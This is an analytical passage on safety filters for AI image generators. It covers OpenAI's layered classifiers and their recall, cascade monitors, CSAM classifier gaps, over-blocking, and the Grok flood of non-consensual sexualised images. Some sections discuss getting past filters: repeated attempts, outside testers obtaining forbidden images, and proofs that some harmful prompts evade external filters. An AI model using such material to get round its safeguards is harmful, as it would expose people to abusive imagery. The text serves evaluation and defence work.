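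Most likely, the model had softened the blatant requests, most of which the filters would have stopped anyway, so the bad images that remained were subtler. This would also explain the sharp fall in the prompt layer's recall, since a text classifier may miss the same harmful requests that the model misses. This explanation is unproven, because thinking mode also uses tools such as web search, which could affect which images go wrong.

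In thinking mode, there is little evidence that the layers share blind spots. Together they missed 58 of the 464 bad images, close to the roughly 56 expected if each layer's misses were independent of the others'.

The safer model is still useful. Users get a picture instead of an error message, and the system depends less on its filters. If both filter layers failed, 6.7% of the images from prompts like these would be bad in thinking mode, against 22.0% in standard mode. Combined recall alone makes thinking mode look less protected, at 87.5% against 96.1%, but a filter's recall depends partly on the images that the model sends it.

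### How far to trust the grader and the prompts

All these figures depend on the grader's count of bad images. Grading each image ten times removes some random error, but it doesn't help with images that the grader consistently misjudges. The most important errors are those the grader shares with the filters. Suppose that 30 of the 2,427 images graded "acceptable" really broke the policy, and that the filters missed all of them too. The grader would be wrong about only 1.2% of those images, but the number of misses would rise from 27 to 57 and combined recall would fall from 96.1% to 92.0%. Some of the original 27 may also have been harmless images that the filters were right to pass. Human reviewers could settle much of this by checking the 27 and a random sample of the 2,427, but the published results don't include such a check.

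A developer's own prompts cover only the kinds of misuse that the developer has thought of. They are useful for comparing two versions of a system, because both get the same requests, but much less useful for predicting what a determined stranger will get the system to produce. The absolute rate of unsafe images also depends on the test. When OpenAI measured Images 2.0 again in September, as a baseline for its successor, 1.64% of the outcomes were unsafe images shown to the user.

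A fixed list of prompts also doesn't account for users who fail and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a nearly 60% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may close the account long before the hundredth. So review after delivery, which the test doesn't measure, may matter a good deal against persistent users.

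### Cascades

Engineers call two filters a cascade when the second uses more computation and examines only what the first has flagged, as in the earlier example of two filters in sequence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on monitoring language models, traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in pictures, where a first step that used little computation rejected the great majority of candidates.

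If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost per request is:

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Anthropic has published detailed costs for the cascades it developed to guard its Claude models. These filters look for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how well an image filter would work, but the same cost calculation applies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the costly one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the costly classifier's cost, *c*₂, is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, less than half the cost of running the costly classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of the 0.43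 because it examines every exchange.

Any further large reduction in compute therefore had to come from the lighter stage. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that adds almost no compute because it uses numbers Claude already computes as it writes.

| System | Compute cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
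| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier on everything | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the cheap stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, whereas the original version added 23.7%. The cascade accounts for part of the reduction. A newer, more efficient classifier had already cut the added compute by a factor of three before Anthropic put another filter in front of it.

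The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. But in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade of two classifiers. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic on for further checking and the system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 of the exchanges sent on ended in a refusal. A lightweight first check can be wrong that often because its mistakes only use some extra computation and the user never notices them.

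A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still severely over-block one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% of those in a much harder one. An image filter could plausibly over-block dermatologists or life-drawing teachers without much effect on its overall rate.

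A plain cascade also catches fewer bad images than a system like OpenAI's, where either layer can block an image on its own. Any bad image that gets past the cascade's cheap first check escapes, because the second check never examines it. Going by OpenAI's counts, its system would have caught 469 of the 685 bad images, or 68% instead of 96%, if the image layer had examined only pictures whose prompts the prompt layer had flagged. A sensible designer would lower the prompt layer's threshold first, which would recover some of the loss but send more traffic to the expensive image check.

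*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss in the screening of web traffic for attacks. A capable model that examined all the traffic escalated 99% of attacks of a type absent from its training. When a crude text-matching model screened the traffic first and forwarded only the most suspicious 20%, the figure fell to 19%. With a better language model in the first stage, it was 79%. The capable model was the same throughout, so the first stage determined most of the result.

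What the lightweight first stage looks for also matters. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's cascade for biological risks starts with a classifier that only checks whether a text is about biology, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start. A topic filter will send many innocent homework questions to the next stage, but a user can only get a harmful request past it by hiding the request's whole subject.

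### What other providers document

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen live traffic (*Exstill*, 2026), but much of this material is about text. Companies vary a good deal in what they document about image filters, which they often present as settings for developers.

In 2025, Google's documentation for Imagen, its image generator for cloud customers, described filters on both prompts and generated images. Developers could choose among several levels of strictness, and a separate setting determined whether images could include no people, adults only, or people of any age. Restricting the age of the people shown is blunt, but it avoids some of the difficulty of judging each image.

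Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud described filters on prompts and outputs in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filters assigned a severity level in each category. Customers could change the level at which content was blocked, but needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Two apps built on the same image model could therefore catch quite different shares of harmful content.

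xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, documented less. Its model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, mentioned filters on requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, but it concentrated on text. None of these three documents gave recall for each layer of an image system, so they don't allow the kind of calculation that OpenAI's 685 images do. A customer who wants to know what Google's or Microsoft's second layer adds would have to run a test with labelled images, and would need to record the verdict of each layer separately.

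## How often do filters miss or wrongly block sexual imagery?

The layer test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 combined results for all kinds of forbidden images, so it doesn't show how well the filters handle sexual ones. In September 2026, OpenAI published results by policy category for the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.5. Very few sexual images got through, and the filters did nearly all of the blocking. But the test was small and included only requests that should be blocked.

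### Sexual prompts in the ChatGPT Images 2.5 test

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and ran them through the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and Images 2.0 for comparison. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. These are the results for sexual content.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
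|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 10.4% (20) | 89.1% (172) | 0.52% (1) |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 14.5% (28) | 84.5% (163) | 1.04% (2) |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% (20) | 87.6% (169) | 2.07% (4) |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The counts in brackets are inferred by assuming 193 prompts, the smallest number that yields all nine percentages. If that number is right, the older system showed four forbidden pictures (2.07%) and Sunburst showed one (0.52%).

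One failure in 193 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.9% for the true failure rate. Four failures give an interval of about 0.6% to 5.2%, so the two ranges overlap a great deal.

OpenAI compared the systems with an exact McNemar test, which suits experiments where both systems get the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both systems had the same result and calculates how often coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, its single failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, which leaves three prompts that only Images 2.0 failed. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value would be 0.25, far above the usual limit of 0.05. OpenAI found no significant difference in the share of forbidden pictures shown, for sexual content or for any other category. With twice as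 many prompts and the same proportions, the most favourable case would have had six prompts that only Images 2.0 failed, and a p-value of about 0.03.

The improvement may still be real, because OpenAI had given its monitor new training since the previous version and had added the combined check on pictures and instructions. But the counts are so low that if the automated grader missed just one forbidden picture among Sunburst's 20 "safe" ones, Sunburst's failure rate would double.

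The gap between sexual content and the other categories is much too large to be due to chance. With Sunburst, only 10.4% of sexual prompts gave a safe picture, against 87.7% of hate prompts, and no other category was below 72.9%. For hate prompts, the model usually drew something acceptable without any filter having to act, and the filters stopped only 11.9%. Preventing sexual images depends far more on blocking, perhaps because the sexual prompts were more blatant and left the model less room to produce a milder picture.

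Weaker filters would raise the failure rate more for sexual prompts than for hate prompts. If the filters let through 1% of the requests they now block, and each of these produced a forbidden picture, the failure rate would rise from 0.52% to about 1.4% for sexual prompts and from 0.36% to about 0.5% for hate prompts.

The sexual filters seem to be among OpenAI's best. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, they caught 172 out of 173, or 99.4%. The same calculation gives about 97% for hate and 78% for the category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Yang and colleagues attribute their results for editing systems to the more than ten years developers have spent improving nudity classifiers, which could also explain the pattern here.

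### What the sexual category leaves out

OpenAI counts an outcome as blocked when its filters stopped the prompt and the user saw no picture. Some of those prompts might have led to an acceptable picture, so the 89.1% is not necessarily the share of prompts that would have produced a forbidden one. This uncertainty hardly affects the 99.4%, because even if half of the blocks were unnecessary, the filters would still have caught 86 of 87 forbidden pictures.

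It would matter more to users with a legitimate request, but the test includes no such requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), about an earlier image generator, reported two scores, one for avoiding unsafe pictures and one for not refusing acceptable requests. It also gave the scores with and without the chat model's own refusals, which helps to separate the model's contribution from the filters'. The 2026 results have no equivalent of the second score, so a filter that blocked every picture containing a person would do extremely well on the sexual prompts, and the results would not show its wrongful blocking.

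The results also don't report sexual images of real people separately. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, make sexual deepfakes more convincing. But it counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in an "other" category, along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Sunburst showed forbidden pictures for 1.64% of prompts in that category, about three times its rate for sexual content. The figure doesn't show how many of those failures, if any, were non-consensual intimate imagery.

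There is also no separate figure for sexual images of children. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors, but it doesn't give the results. The best public evidence on children concerns a different tool, the classifier OpenAI released two months later.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

OpenAI released the classifier and its model card on the same day (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes how a model was built and how well it works. ROOST calls this one the first for a CSAM classifier. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The tests covered photographs and AI-generated material.

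The card describes two sorts of evaluation. In the offline evaluation, OpenAI ran the classifier on a labeled test set kept apart from the training data. The card also has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated images. Without it, copies of training images could end up in the test set and make the classifier look better than it is on new images.

The online evaluation used real traffic and produced the estimate mentioned earlier of 48% fewer flags for about the same number of abusive images. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that the images were uploads to ChatGPT and that the saving may differ elsewhere. A dating app or a medical service receives different kinds of pictures, so its filter produces different kinds of false alarms.

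The 48% reduction in flags also doesn't measure how much abuse both tools miss. "About the same number" compares the new classifier with the old one, not with the true total. The reduction would be the same whether the old tool found 100 of 110 abusive images, which would make the new one very good, or 100 of 300, which would make both poor.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results, but each measured something different. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Newsroom America reports that at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a ban is a decision about a user, and a company may have good reasons to flag a case and not ban anyone. The 72% also covers only fal's high-confidence flags, which should be the most accurate. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90%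 of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall is encouraging because a drawing has few of the visual features of a photograph, but without a precision figure, a reader can't tell how many innocent cartoons the classifier would also have flagged.

The classifier has a separate signal for whether an abusive image may be AI-generated. Reviewers can use it to decide which images to examine first, such as photographs that might show a child still in danger. OpenAI doesn't treat a score as proof of abuse and says experts have to review the images. ROOST, citing the model card, adds that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

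### The gap for Black children

The largest published weakness is the racial gap mentioned earlier. The classifier's main signal missed 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups (recall of 61.3% against 84.5% to 90.3%). It was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child.

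The difference between groups can be even greater when an offender uploads several images, because each one gives the classifier another chance. If its errors were unrelated, the classifier would miss all the images in a set of three about 5.8% of the time for a Black child, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% for the other groups. Images from one series usually resemble each other, so the errors are probably related and these figures are too low for every group. But more images wouldn't necessarily close the gap between groups.

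Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the numbers and expect it to investigate the causes and demonstrate an improvement. They don't conclude that the classifier is worse than its competitors. No other developer of such classifiers publishes a model card, so outsiders can't compare them. Other researchers have documented similar disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years, so the problem is older than OpenAI's classifier and probably wider. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes University of Bristol research that found existing CSAM tools often underperform on victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

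OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, which limits what it can correct by itself. Rodriguez and colleagues think classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, probably have a different pattern of errors. They also object to the American racial categories, because these don't measure how a person looks and an image classifier can use only appearance. Results by skin tone might show more clearly where it fails.

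A provider that uses the classifier can't easily close the gap by changing the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more abuse of Black children, but it would also flag more innocent images of everyone and give reviewers more to check. Lowering the threshold for Black children alone would require another system to estimate each child's race, and that system would make errors too. Better training data would avoid both problems but take longer.

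Figures like these are rare partly because publishing first is risky. A company that reveals a gap this large invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, which a competitor avoids if it has never measured its own classifier or has kept the results private. ROOST's staff and their co-authors have called this the "tragedy of first movers". In its card, OpenAI asks for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

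### Comparing filters on the same images

Researchers can legally share test images of adult sexual content, so filters for it are easier to compare. UnsafeBench is a public collection of images that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Wizwand's *Multimodal Content Moderation on UnsafeBench Sexual Text+Visual* lists results from March 2026 for three filters on the sexual part of the collection. ShieldGemma-2 is an open-weight filter from Google, LlavaGuard is an open-weight filter from academic researchers, and KidsNanny is a product meant to protect children online.

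The counts in this table are inferred from the percentages in the listing, which fit a set of 155 sexual images and a little over 100 allowed ones.

| Filter | Sexual images caught (of 155) | Recall | Allowed images wrongly flagged | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 140 | 90.3% | 34 | 80.5% | 0.1 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 116 | 74.8% | 22 | 84.1% | 4.1 seconds |
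| ShieldGemma-2 | 62 | 40.0% | 23 | 72.9% | 1.1 seconds |

ShieldGemma-2 missed 93 of the 155 sexual images, yet it wrongly flagged about as many allowed images as LlavaGuard did. A higher threshold for flagging can't explain both results, because it would have reduced the false alarms. Part of the explanation may be that the filter and the people who labelled the images had different definitions of sexual content. If a filter is designed to flag only explicit acts, a suggestive pose that the labellers marked as unsafe will count as a miss. A service choosing a filter should therefore compare the definitions before the scores.

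The choice between the other two, KidsNanny and LlavaGuard, is less obvious. KidsNanny caught 24 more sexual images but wrongly flagged 12 more allowed ones, which looks like a good trade in a set where most of the images are sexual. The false alarms would matter far more on a service where sexual images are rare. KidsNanny was also about 36 times as fast, so a provider could check far more images with it in the same time.

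All three filters wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the allowed images. That rate would be too high for a large service's ordinary traffic, which is mostly landscapes, pets and screenshots. The allowed images in this part of the collection seem instead to be near misses, such as people in swimwear, where accurate filtering matters most. The ranking also needs some caution because the results appear to come from KidsNanny's own developers.

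Filters also have to recognise age, particularly the proxy systems that look for nudity and a young person in the same picture. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared ways of finding pictures of children in training data, so that developers could remove them before training an image generator. The best method found 94% of them. In a training set of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures. The best methods also needed a lot of computing power.

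In a proxy system, these errors add up. If one component recognised 90% of nude pictures and another recognised 94% of children, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 85% of the pictures that showed both nudity and a child. Child detection may also be harder in abuse images than in ordinary photographs, where clothes, toys and classrooms help reveal a person's age. This is a good reason to train on real cases, as OpenAI and NCMEC did, though few organisations can.

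### Lawful images that filters block

People are less likely to hear about a wrongly blocked image than a missed one. A missed image may make the news, but a teacher who can't generate an anatomical drawing will probably use another tool. The errors also affect some people more than others.

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined how the results of three widely used "not safe for work" image classifiers varied with the gender, skin tone and age of the people shown. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday things. They also made more mistakes on images of younger people and of people with lighter skin. To find out why, Leu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced each result.

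The result for skin tone may be related to the gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned people may associate light skin with sexual content and give those pictures higher scores. It would then catch more of the forbidden pictures of light-skinned people, but also wrongly flag more of the innocent ones. Dark-skinned people would have fewer false alarms but less protection. This connection is only a possibility, because no study has tested OpenAI's classifier for it and the two sets of results cover different tools and kinds of image. A developer could check it by publishing the false-positive rate for each group beside the recall.

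Health images cause similar errors. Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in the Guardian in 2023 that commercial classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon had rated a US National Cancer Institute picture of a clinical breast examination as racy or explicit. These tools have changed since then, but a classifier that gives little weight to the surroundings can still confuse a bare breast in a medical leaflet with one in pornography. Filters that apply a written policy should handle such cases better if the policy makes an exception for medicine and the filter follows it.

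Even a low rate of wrongful blocking affects many people. OpenAI's output is 4 billion images a week, so a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would stop 4 million acceptable pictures a week.

To measure over-blocking of particular groups, testers need pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. They could ask for two men kissing and for a man and a woman kissing, in the same setting and clothes, and compare how often the system blocks each. If it blocked the first more often over many pairs, the couple's sex would be the only plausible reason. The same method works for a male and a female torso in a diagram about skin cancer, or for a classical nude and a modern photograph in the same pose. OpenAI's 193 sexual prompts can't reveal such differences, because a block always counted as a success.

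### Determined users and the limits of filtering

Outside testers, who can look for weaknesses as a determined user would, still obtained forbidden images from leading products in June and October 2026. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that in the June case a British AI security startup got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from the public version of ChatGPT. The researchers also said that people could misuse the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", and that it has several layers of protection.

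A finding like this proves that a motivated person could get such pictures, but it doesn't show how many attempts it took or how many users would succeed. The filter could still have a low failure rate on OpenAI's own prompts. OpenAI's reply doesn't establish that people can no longer get such pictures, since new safeguards against one type of prompt may work and still leave other types untouched.

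Better filters may not close every such gap. In a 2025 paper on language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient prompt filter can be reliable for some models. An attacker can easily construct harmful prompts for these models that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. They also described a natural setting in which filtering the output is computationally infeasible.

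The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions, which hold that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve within a given amount of computation. Mathematicians haven't proved these assumptions, but much of modern encryption depends on similar ones. The proofs apply to filters that stand outside the model and don't use its internal workings. The result on prompts also depends on the filter doing much less computation than the model, because such a filter can't always work out how the model will interpret a request. This condition often holds in practice because providers want to keep the cost of filtering down.

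The result concerns the worst case. Ball and colleagues showed that models with this weakness exist, not that every filter on every product fails or that an ordinary user could find the prompts. A filter could have this weakness and still stop 99% of the sexual requests people actually make. A provider can still make attacks slower and more expensive, and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

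The proofs also do not rule out checks that are part of the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement about harm has to be part of its intelligence, which supports training the model itself to behave safely. Anthropic's probe uses numbers that Claude has already computed, so it is at least somewhat different from the external filters that the proofs cover. The result on prompts would also not apply to a filter that used as much computing power as the generator, but few providers would pay for that much computing on every image.

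Checks on finished pictures may have their own advantage, because an image that a person can recognise as sexual at a glance must contain the evidence that it is sexual. However, the image does not show whether the people in it consented or the exact age of a young adult.

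## What did the Grok case show about filters in use?

Image generators normally deliver their pictures in private, so outsiders learn about their filters mostly from tests. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception because it posts replies publicly from its own account on Musk's social network, X. From late December 2025, that account posted millions of pictures, many of them sexualised edits of photographs of real people, and researchers could count them.

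### From a new feature to a partial ban

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode on Grok's own website that let users generate adult content, including nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European NGO AI Forensics. Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). On X, anyone could reply to another person's photograph, tag the Grok account and ask for a change. The account then posted the altered picture publicly.

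On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

On 2 January, the Grok account posted: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Fatimah (2026) reported the post the next day in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Since the account belongs to the chatbot, the post is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers had found. Musk himself said on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

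X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image creation on the Grok account to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before this change and nearly all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate, the limit would have cut the total by 78% without forbidding any kind of request.

X's next restriction, announced on 14 January, was a set of technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled some similar requests. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

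### How many images were there?

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, provided the first large sample. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the Grok account had posted for about 8,500 users since 25 December, without selecting them by content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. It classified 2% of all the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

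Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found a similar share of people in minimal attire. A check of that size supports the 53% to within about ten percentage points, but it is a weak test of the 2%, because 100 images would include only about two young people. The 2% also includes harmless pictures and people who look exactly 18. Bouchaud therefore went through the young-looking group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire. Those images make up 0.15% of the sample, which is a better guide to the abuse of children than the 2%. That share could still be too low, since Gemini may have taken some teenagers for adults and nobody reviewed those images.

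The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's X account posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. From this, CCDH estimated that the account had posted 3,002,712 sexualised images in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000.

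The estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children depends on far fewer images, so its range is proportionally wider, at about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes in classifying the images.

The definition matters much more to the larger estimate. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. It did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The count could therefore include adults who asked Grok to show them on a beach in swimwear. Harrison Dupré (2026) goes further than CCDH's count when she writes of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images" in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex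 Allegations*.

Even so, many of the edits were probably non-consensual. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account and found that 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of the replies, the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover all kinds of mentions, including questions, and about a quarter or more of the mentions asked for an image.

Conger and colleagues made a more cautious estimate for the New York Times. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that the account had posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether the pictures were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were probably sexualised images of women. Their estimate left out men and children, which would explain part of the difference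 from CCDH's figure.

Independent researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The hourly figures in the next two rows of this table are averages calculated from the totals.

| Who made the estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images | Images per hour |
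|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not given | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | about 11,400 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |

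The three hourly figures use different definitions but are within a factor of two of each other, so the account probably posted well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks.

The number of sexualised images of children is much less certain. If Bouchaud's 0.15% had applied to all 4.6 million images, there would have been about 6,900 instead of 23,000. The two samples cover different dates and used different definitions, and judging age from a picture is hard for people as well as models. Oregon's lawsuit also cites a rate of one such image every 41 seconds, but this is just the Center's 23,000 spread over eleven days.

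### Tests after the announced fix

On X itself, the share of the Grok account's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. Most of this fall must have come before X announced its technical measures on the 14th. X may have switched on a filter before announcing it, or the paying users who remained may have requested different kinds of images.

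After X announced the new curbs, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of requests to alter photographs, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The photographs included some of fully clothed colleagues. The reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs did not consent, which makes the test unusually informative because a filter normally has no information about consent.

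| Reuters' test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second round | 43 | 29 | 67% |
| Both rounds | 98 | 74 | 76% |

The counts come from Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary of Reuters' findings. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person, according to TechStory.

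The lower share in the second round is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the requests were independent. They probably weren't, since a few reporters wrote them all. The 76% isn't the rate for ordinary users, because the reporters chose requests that a safe system should reject.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined similar requests, according to dev.ua. Reuters could not tell from the outside whether a filter or the model itself had blocked the requests. Dev.ua also reports that Grok did not produce full nudity in the tests.

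The results also depended on where people used Grok. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but that the chatbot still made them on request. The news site MediaNama found that even the public account still undressed women in some photographs, and that X applied the restrictions inconsistently across paid accounts.

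X and xAI did not give Reuters a detailed response. xAI repeatedly sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This suggests that xAI had not thoroughly checked its stored pictures against the rules it had announced in January, even though a classifier can examine old files as easily as new ones. Some of the deepfakes could have been months old, so they don't prove that the generator would still have made them in June.

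### A failed filter or a permissive rule?

A filter fails if it passes something its operator forbids. If the operator allows the material, the filter has worked as intended, and any fault lies with the rule. The Grok case seems to include both filter failures and material that the operator allowed.

Sexualised images of children were clearly failures by this standard. X had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, and xAI's rules also prohibited it. The model didn't decline the requests, and either the filters missed the images or xAI had no adequate filter for them.

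Edits that put adults in bikinis are harder to classify. In mid-January, X said it would no longer allow people to ask the Grok account for such images of real people, which implies that it had allowed them until then. CCDH's 3 million images therefore can't serve as a count of filter misses, because the system's rules may have permitted many of them.

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued over Grok in November 2026, argue that xAI made this choice deliberately to attract users. Virginia wrote in its complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and cited xAI's published system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. The prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. Such instructions would make the model decline less often but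 would not directly affect a separate filter, so they are good evidence of what xAI wanted from the model and weaker evidence about its filters.

AI Forensics similarly argues that users got the images on X with simple requests and had no need to circumvent anything. The company, which has since become part of Musk's SpaceX and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), said in November 2026 that people who tried to make such material had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The two claims may concern different products, because AI Forensics was writing about the public account on X, whereas the company was referring to Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. But Reuters openly told the chatbot that the subjects hadn't consented, so its requests were hardly disguised.

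Some evidence points to neglect rather than a decision about sexual content. Bouchaud found Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS among the account's images, and concluded from the wording of the requests that input filtering was insufficient. A wish to offer adult content wouldn't explain those images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents, and that the guardrails "were removed, or never built". Outsiders can't yet tell which, and the answer may differ between guardrails.

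Oregon's complaint alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, adequate testing before release and independent evaluation. SpaceXSI replied, Silverman reports, that it runs classifiers on every prompt before generation and on every finished output, the same two layers that OpenAI uses. However, the company made the statement ten months after the flood of images and didn't say when the classifiers began to work this way, what thresholds they use or how much they catch. Both claims could be true if the company improved its filtering between January and November. The classifiers could also have examined every image in January and passed most of them because the rules or thresholds were loose.

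### What outsiders couldn't count

All the estimates of scale count images that the Grok account published. To work out how often the safeguards succeeded, researchers would also need to know how many requests the safeguards stopped. Suppose the account published 3 million sexualised images. The safeguards would have stopped about 9% of requests if people had asked 3.3 million times, and 90% if they had asked 30 million times.

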